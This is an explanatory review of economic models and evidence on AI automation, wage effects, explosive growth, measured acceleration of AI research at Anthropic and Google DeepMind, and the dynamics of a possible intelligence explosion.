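Software is about 2% of American GDP. About two-thirds of GDP goes to workers, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive tasks, which would make cognitive work a third of GDP.

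| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

They favour a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work would make the country only 19% richer (18% in their draft). This result depends heavily on σ, which nobody has been able to measure in an economy where machines do most of the cognitive work.

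The calculation also leaves out anything else that lawyers and programmers might produce once AI takes over their work. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, those tasks would have 50% more input, and the gain would be about 78%. That figure is too high, since many lawyers would not do well as electricians, but some would surely find other useful work.

Weak links can protect jobs as well as limit growth. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones explains that radiologists do more than read scans, so automating that task can make the rest of their work more valuable. Uber drivers don't have this protection, because a self-driving car can take over the whole job.

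### Automating the remaining tasks

Weak links limit output only until someone automates them. With σ at 0.3, making 95% of the economy infinitely productive would raise GDP just 3.6-fold, but automating all of it would remove the limit. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task. If people must always do some tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

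So the argument is about the last few per cent. Jones and Tonetti's examples include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Engineers may eventually build a robot that can do the rewiring, but better robots wouldn't replace athletes, because spectators want to watch people. If human services became very expensive compared with everything else, though, many customers might decide that a machine was good enough.

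Historical evidence gives the reply some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Businesses have evidently been removing weak links for a long time. But the estimate is fragile, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks people had automated and when. In their main results, machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers'. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

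Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in their model new ideas help all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim research at the bottlenecks, where a solution would earn the most. The model also lacks digital workers, whose number could grow with investment and relieve the shortage of human labour. These are reasonable criticisms, but Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

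Bottlenecks could also persist despite rapid progress in AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI might improve quickly at work that a computer can easily check, such as making code run faster, and much more slowly at managing a hospital.

### Wages when workers can be copied

If an employer can copy workers, their pay should fall. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is deciding whether to copy herself. The copy needs no childhood or law school, so it could borrow money to buy its computer and immediately start repaying the loan from its wages. Making another copy is worthwhile as long as wages exceed the minimum a copy would accept. Even if only one lawyer were willing to copy herself, her copies would fill the market until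 the wage fell to her minimum, and many other lawyers would lose their jobs.

A language model needs no minimum income, so the floor on wages for work it can do is the cost of running it. Running a GPT-6.2 Astra instance for a human working year costs about $15,600. If it could fully replace an employee, competition would push the wage for that job towards that figure. If the cost of the same AI work then fell by three-quarters each year, the floor would be under $1,000 two years later.

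But wages affect the cost of hardware. If an agent could do a $100,000 job for $15,600, employers would compete for chips and drive up the price of running it. While chips were scarce, the wage would fall and the cost of an agent would rise until they met somewhere between the two figures, and chip owners would keep much of the difference.

Hanson expected other delays too. Workers learn most jobs largely by watching colleagues, which takes time even for a fast upload. A family of copies might also agree to limit its numbers to keep the price of its labor up. Hanson thought copies would think too much alike to do well in creative trades, and tests of teams built from a single AI model give this some support.

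Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains that if AI labour grows much faster than other capital, such as factories and roads, each additional worker has less to work with and adds less to output. People who compete with AI for work would then earn less. Wages could hold up better if factories multiplied as fast as agents, or if customers still wanted people for certain jobs.

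### Hanson's growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built these ideas into a standard model of growth:

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma}$$

L is labour, M is computers, K is all other capital and A is the general level of technology. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when its input grows by 1%. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that population grows by 1.5% a year and technology by 1%, and that computer prices halve every two years. Under these assumptions, the economy grows at a familiar 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years.

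Once machines become cheap enough to do human jobs, people can buy more labour every time the price of computers falls. Computers and labour together have an exponent of 0.27, compared with 0.02 for computers alone, so falling computer prices have a far larger effect on growth. Growth jumps to 45% a year, so the economy doubles every 18 months. Wages fall as fast as computer prices, by half every two years, although people who own capital could still become much richer. If customers insist on human workers for some services, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months.

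Hanson's result differs so much from Jones and Tonetti's mainly because his formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, the value at which output has no ceiling in the earlier two-input example. Hanson also assumed that factories could produce any number of machines instantly and that computer prices would keep halving every two years.

Hanson nevertheless considered the estimate conservative, because technology in the model improves at a fixed rate. In a variant where technology improves with experience of production, cutting the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 reduces the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 there is no steady growth rate, and growth accelerates without end. A model this sensitive can show that very fast growth is possible but is a poor guide to when it might begin. He had separately projected from historical trends, with large uncertainty,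 that the economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025, but this did not happen.

### The debate over explosive growth

Economists call growth "explosive" when it is about ten times as fast as today's, or roughly 30% a year. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that this could happen if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Some of the output would be invested in more machines, which would produce more goods and ideas, and the ideas would raise output again. Over the last two centuries, people have become much richer without having ever larger families, so the supply of researchers hasn't kept up with income in this way. With digital researchers, a company can use extra income to increase the supply by buying more chips.

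In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave three reasons to expect explosive growth: more AI workers would also produce more ideas, their number could grow very quickly, and automating many tasks within a short period would itself cause a large jump in output. They also considered nine objections, including that governments might restrict AI and that production might run short of something AI can't make. Developers might also be unable to make systems reliable enough for wide use, and automation might spread too slowly to produce a jump.

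Erdil and Besiroglu thought most of the nine counterarguments to explosive growth were unlikely to be decisive. They found such growth plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but didn't think high confidence was warranted. Regulation and physical bottlenecks were among the main uncertainties. These two seem the hardest to dismiss, because more intelligence doesn't directly remove either.

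### Experiments, robots, rules and customers

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. It estimates that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. It predicts that the gains will be uneven, because mathematics, computer science and computational biology can advance through reasoning and simulation, while particle physics and drug development need slow or expensive experiments.

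Designing a drug instantly wouldn't shorten the years of tests in patients, but better reasoning about which drugs to test could still help a great deal. If better selection raised the share of tested drugs that work from, say, one in ten to two in ten, the same hospitals and patients would yield twice as many medicines. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) treats such selection as the central problem once hypotheses become easy to generate. Agents have to weigh how plausible an idea is, what a test would cost and how much uncertainty it would remove, even before using computation on a simulation.

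Physical work also needs robots, and a manufacturer has to build each one. Even good control software can take decades to reach customers. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years since a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the American military research agency. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that AI also can't create more land or natural resources. It might, however, find ways to use less of them.

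Some delays are written into rules. In 2020, nearly a month passed between the announcement of trial results for the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine and the key American meeting on its emergency authorisation. The regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. An AI system could have drafted every document in an hour, but the notice period would have been just as long. Governments can change such rules, and might in an emergency, but only as fast as human politics allows.

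Customers also need time to adopt new products. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Even if a company could design a new accounting system every day, its clients wouldn't want to learn a new one that often.

### Developers and scientists

The best-known measurement of AI's effect on skilled work outside the AI labs, a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, is now out of date. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

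The models in that trial dated from early 2025. New data in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) suggest that later models do speed developers up substantially. METR no longer trusts its trials to measure the size of the effect, because some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. Suppose AI cuts five of a developer's ten one-hour tasks to 20 minutes each and doesn't affect the rest. The true time saving is 33%, but if the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI helps with, the trial shows a saving of only 19%.

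METR describes another method, in which Amy Deng studied 5,305 transcripts of its staff's Claude Code sessions, but this method gives only an upper limit on the gain. The estimate is probably too high, partly because people use agents most where agents help most, and partly because they ask agents for things they would never have bothered to do themselves.

The best recent evidence on scientists is *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. That would let someone do about 1.2 times as much work in a 40-hour week. But the scientists estimated their own savings, and the developers in METR's study were badly wrong about theirs.

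About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) also describes automated methods that often produce claims faster than anyone can independently check them. A longer backlog can be useful, because a laboratory with more ideas to choose from can test better ones. But it also means that the hours AI saves are a poor measure of how many discoveries scientists make.

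### Forecasts for the whole economy

Forecasts made in 2024 were mostly modest. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data and estimated 0.7 points. After ten years, the economy would be about 1% larger under Acemoglu's estimate and about 7% larger under Aghion and Bunel's.

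Jones and Tonetti's own simulations, from March 2026, extend further into the future. In one, automation continues at its historical pace, and annual growth in America rises slowly from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks must always be done by people.

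By May, Jones had raised the 2040 growth figure in the fast scenario to 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that this is too low and predicts at least 30%, because it expects automation to arrive earlier than Jones does.

| Forecast | Main assumption | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Modest effects over a decade | Less than 0.1 points a year on productivity growth |
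| Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's approach with different data | 0.7 points a year on productivity growth |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow | Automation continues at its past pace | Income 13% above trend in 2060 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast | All machines improve like computers | Growth of nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | Automation comes earlier | Growth of at least 30% by 2040 |
| Hanson | Machines can do nearly every job | Growth of 45% a year |

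The fast simulation is more a scenario than a forecast. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the historical rate, so it was already ahead of the real economy. The slow simulation relies on patterns that mostly predate capable digital agents. By 2030, growth is above 6% in the fast simulation and still close to 2% in the slow one, a gap large enough to show up in ordinary economic statistics.

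## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI companies are a good place to look for the effect of digital agents on research, because they use the agents before their customers do and keep detailed records of the work. Their results seem to conflict. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI research, but in November METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI.

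Companies publish figures on how much code AI writes, how many research tasks it leads, how productive each researcher is and how quickly new models improve. Code output can rise eightfold while models improve only slightly faster, so these four measures are not interchangeable, though people often treat them as if they were.

### Code and tasks

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merging means adding finished code to the company's shared programs. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code and not just suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges, but also that nobody has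 audited Anthropic's figures, which came out days after the company filed to go public.

Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. A model may write 400 lines where a careful engineer would have written 100.

In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude led 26% of its model research. If that meant Claude had taken over 26% of the researchers' working time and nothing else had changed, they could do about 1.35 times as much work (1/0.74). The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, because someone has to check its work.

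OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents could complete alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

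Checking an agent's work and redoing its failed attempts reduce the time saved. Suppose a researcher needs three hours to do a task and half an hour to check an agent's attempt. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, the task takes the researcher 2.1 hours on average, so the work goes about 1.4 times as fast.

AI has produced far larger gains on some narrow tasks. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But training a new Claude model has not become 52 times as fast, presumably because engineers had already removed most of the inefficiency from the code they use for that.

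### From more code to better models

Eightfold code output may still imply a substantial gain for each researcher. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. One standard formula of this kind is

$$R = C^{a} \times O^{1-a}$$

where R is a researcher's output, C the code produced, O all the other work, and a the share of the researcher's effort that goes into code. If that share is a third, eight times as much code doubles output, since 8<sup>1/3</sup> = 2. If it is a quarter, output rises 1.7-fold.

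Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If half of the new code were padding, the amount of useful code would have risen only fourfold, and a researcher who puts a third of their effort into code would produce 1.6 times as much research. Others at METR disagree with the note's assumptions and conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

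If researchers become twice as productive but the computing power for their experiments stays the same, the pace of research less than doubles. By the constant-elasticity formula, it rises by a third if the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power is 0.5, and by 41% if it is 1.

Faster research speeds up only the part of AI progress that comes from better algorithms. By Genewein and colleagues' estimate, effective compute doubles 3.5 times a year, with 1.6 doublings from algorithms and 1.9 from hardware. If research goes a third faster, algorithms contribute 2.1 doublings and the total rises to 4.0, so an eightfold increase in code would have made models improve only 15% faster.

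The table repeats this calculation for larger gains in productivity. It assumes that every doubling of effective compute improves models by the same amount.

| Productivity of each researcher | Rate of model improvement, elasticity 0.5 | Rate of model improvement, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.15 times | 1.19 times |
| 4 times | 1.27 times | 1.45 times |
| 12 times | 1.38 times | 2.12 times |

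### What researchers report about themselves

The fourfold and twelvefold figures in the table come from Anthropic's staff. Those who used Claude Mythos Preview estimated that it made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic said that this matched its internal experience. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research explains that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff instead worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood calls this fourfold "serial labor acceleration" and considers it very unlikely.

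Even an accurate report of how much AI speeds up someone's work can overstate how much value it adds. A researcher who used to draw one graph by hand might ask an agent for twenty. Each graph takes a fraction of the time, but the first is probably the most useful. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately. The workers estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

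Even these answers are uncertain, since the open-source developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also thought Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

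OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output were proportional to headcount, matching the full team's output with 60% of its members would imply a 1.67-fold gain from the agents. Because of the parallel penalty, losing 40% of the members reduces output by less than 40%, and with λ at 0.5 the implied gain is 1.29-fold. Both figures are much lower than the ones from Anthropic's staff, though the companies and the questions were different.

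OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October, up 62% in a month. At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price, $2,400 a day would pay for about 13 instances generating text around the clock. The top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Surveys and code counts can't show whether models are improving faster. To find out, METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and data on how much Anthropic's staff spent on agents. They also interviewed about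 15 key employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR doesn't accept payment for such work, but that AI companies give it access to models and free tokens.

Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, Anthropic makes roughly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. METR's own estimate, which also allows for faults in the index, is more cautious. METR thinks progress has been about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

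The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and the newer models raised it to 1.9. The internal models also make it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, which Mowshowitz points out someone could argue from the public models alone.

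METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If 80% means four-fifths of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have made Anthropic's models improve about 1.7 times as fast as before. Anthropic's researchers told METR that most of AI's contribution came from assisting people rather than working on its own, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

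By October, Anthropic staff estimated in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive with the company's strongest internal model as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

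Under the table's rough model, the polls and the index may be consistent. At an elasticity of 1, speeding up model improvement 1.7-fold would require researchers to be nearly seven times as productive. At 0.5, no productivity gain would be enough, since even unlimited research labour would speed it up only 1.45-fold. So if METR is right about AI's effect, either computing power limits research less than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or agents also help in ways the model leaves out, such as getting more from each experiment.

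METR found no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would seriously hold back further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also doesn't show whether the acceleration could sustain itself.

### What METR couldn't publish

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal. Publishing the evidence might not settle the matter, since much of it has several plausible interpretations and METR's own team still disagrees about it.

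Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis.

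Anthropic had published a lower estimate in its August risk report, saying that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). This may be consistent with METR's figure of 1.9, which compares the present with the past and includes causes other than AI. Without those other causes, METR's estimate is also below two. But METR, which had also seen a private version of the risk report, said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

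### Google DeepMind's figures

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, has a section headed "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "End-to-end" means the whole process of making better models, rather than single steps such as writing code.

Google DeepMind tracks AI progress with an index built from 92 tests. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the index rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards. The later rate is 1.3 times the earlier one, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Over six months, the faster rate adds only about 0.16 points, which one unusually good model could produce. One model, Argon, did score above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

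AI writes more than 75% of the company's production code, nearly as large a share as at Anthropic. But staff delegated only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. People also remain central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and finding out why a training run has gone wrong. Google DeepMind supplemented its measurements with a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, a small group but one that can see whole projects.

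Google's leaders have sounded more enthusiastic. In the week of Argon's public release, co-founder Sergey Brin said Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, said advances in recursive self-improvement had sped up the development of its recent models and improved their performance, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*.

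Both remarks could be true alongside the October report, since AI can help with every model without making the index rise faster than before. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after the November launch of Neon, a Gemini model. Still, the report is better evidence about the period it covers, because it gives numbers and a statistical test and the interview gave neither.

### Why the two companies' results differ

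The two studies are less alike than their headlines suggest.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 92 tests |
| Start of the recent period | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Recent pace relative to earlier pace | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 1.3, not statistically significant |
| Code written by AI | More than 80% | More than 75% |
| Work led by AI | 26% of model research | 11.9% of code changes |
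| Main explanation for recent gains | AI, according to METR | Investment and computing power for Argon |

The dates alone could account for much of the gap. If a company's pace doubled in October 2025 and stayed there, comparing the six months after April 2026 with the twelve months before would show a rise of only a third, close to what Google DeepMind found. Half of that earlier year would already be at the faster pace, so its average would be 1.5 times the original. Comparing against a longer earlier period would show more of the increase.

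Anthropic's baseline, by contrast, may be too low. METR warns that the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 1.3 times what METR measured for that period, the acceleration falls from 1.9 times to about 1.5 times.

METR says that Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify, which could make progress look faster than it is. Ramez Naam makes a broader version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents doing far worse at real research than benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has released less detail.

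However, an index that always overstates models' abilities by the same amount wouldn't make progress appear to accelerate. The bias would have to grow, for example because developers had begun to train models much more heavily on tasks that a computer can check. METR also notes that growth in Anthropic's index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

Computing power is less likely to explain Anthropic's result, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. It may explain more at Google DeepMind, which says computing power contributed to Argon's high score. If so, AI's own contribution there could be even smaller than the 1.3-fold rise.

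There may also be a real difference between the companies. Anthropic's staff use internal models they consider much more useful than earlier ones, and the company says Claude leads about a quarter of its model research. Google DeepMind's Argon solves only about half the tasks in an internal test. But the 26% in the table measures research led by Claude, while the 11.9% measures code changes delegated to Gemini, so the figures don't show which company has automated more.

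Both results are uncertain enough that the two companies could be quite similar. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were 1.3, which is also Google DeepMind's central estimate for itself. A fairer comparison would apply one index to both companies' internal models over the same dates, but both would have to share scores they now keep secret.

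## Whether faster AI research leads to takeoff

In 1965 I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity "could design even better machines", so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the argument depends on repetition, with each new machine designing the next. But Good left out that each machine, though a better researcher than the last, also faces a harder problem, because earlier machines have already made the easier improvements.

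*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example of how the process could stall. The first digital researchers produce a generation that performs twice as well as they do, but that generation can produce only a 1.5-fold improvement in the next. If the extra gain keeps halving, to 1.25-fold, then 1.125-fold and so on, performance never reaches five times its starting level. The paper also mentions the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959. It saved researchers, including Xerox's own engineers, trips to the library, so in a sense it helped to design the next photocopier, but the effect was far too weak to sustain itself.

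AI developers have already used up some easy improvements that can be made only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

### When acceleration sustains itself

Jones's equation for the production of ideas can show whether researchers improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It sets the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A equal to a constant θ times I<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>, where I is the research input, λ is the parallel penalty and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 41% longer than the one before.

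Automated researchers change this because better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips C stays fixed, and doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers the chips can run. The research input is then C × A, and the growth rate of efficiency is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

This rate rises with A if λ is greater than β (λ/β > 1). Each doubling of A then takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before.

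Suppose that λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months. If β is 0.5, λ/β is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. The first ten doublings take 3.7 years and the next ten take half as long. Infinitely many doublings would take 7.5 years, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite by then. If β is 0.75, λ/β is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last, so the first ten take 8.3 years.

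These cases assume that models become cheaper to run at the same rate as training becomes more efficient, which may overstate the savings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates in a footnote that halving the cost of running a model by making it smaller takes a fourfold gain in training efficiency. Progress would then accelerate only if λ/2 exceeded β, and it would slow down in both cases. But the price of running models of a given ability has fallen about as fast as training efficiency has risen, or faster.

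Researchers can estimate λ/β from past growth. During steady growth, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of the research input. Epoch AI explains that if efficiency has grown faster than the input, returns to research are high enough for the loop to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. They also list other estimates of algorithmic progress, which give very different ratios if the research input still triples.

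| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| First stage of training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| First stage of training, older estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages, recent estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

### How strong the loop is now

The equation assumes that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026, derive a condition that can also apply while people and AI work together. Acceleration sustains itself if

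$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

where r is the return to research, equivalent to λ/β in the simple model. The second term is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and the third is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

Doubling a model's effective training compute adds about 4.5 points to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of capability. If r is 1, research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles just to maintain the pace. A 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, so each point must raise research productivity by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to maintain the pace.

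The best estimate Cunningham and colleagues could make was a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain, which is 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

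Neither number is reliable. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. If they improve 1.5-fold, the threshold is above 40%. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and it applies to people's work, which is only one input to research. In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

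The productivity gain per index point could also have risen recently without showing in the average since early 2025. Anthropic's informal staff polls, though very weak evidence, suggest that productivity doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the company's strongest internal model in October. If the two models are less than five index points apart, that doubling would be a gain of more than 15% per point.

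A one-time doubling in the pace of progress, such as METR found at Anthropic, doesn't show that the condition is met. Suppose a new tool makes research twice as fast but never improves. With β at 0.5 and a fixed staff, the pace falls back to its old level once efficiency has risen fourfold. Anthropic was also adding chips and staff, whereas self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without further additions. A pace that kept rising after researchers had subtracted the effect of growth in those inputs would be better evidence.

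### More researchers or better ones

The simple equation treats research as a single quantity, so enough poor researchers can always replace a good one. Tadepalli considers this implausible, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do at first. AI progress lets the same chips do more work on tasks that AI can already perform (greater efficiency) and lets AI perform more kinds of tasks (greater capability). Neither can replace the other, because the remaining human tasks hold research back if only efficiency improves, and the same amount of AI work is spread over more and more tasks if only capability does.

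With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution of 0.61, unlimited AI labour would multiply research output about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%. The calculation assumes that people move to the remaining tasks, which partly explains the large gains. Acceleration can therefore begin before AI automates all research, provided the share of human tasks keeps shrinking fast enough.

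For acceleration to sustain itself, the return from each kind of progress must exceed 1, like λ/β in the simple model. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of simulations overall, but in none of the 20% with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the 20% with the fastest. Better measurements of efficiency progress would therefore do more to settle whether faster research leads to takeoff than further tests of what AI can do.

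The capability estimate uses METR's time horizons, which are measured on software and research tasks with clear results. If agents improve more slowly at choosing questions and abandoning bad ideas, as the shadow evaluations suggest, the true figure could be lower.

### Whether experiments hold AI back

Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments. More digital researchers may help little if they are all waiting for the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. They studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as prices changed between 2014 and 2024.

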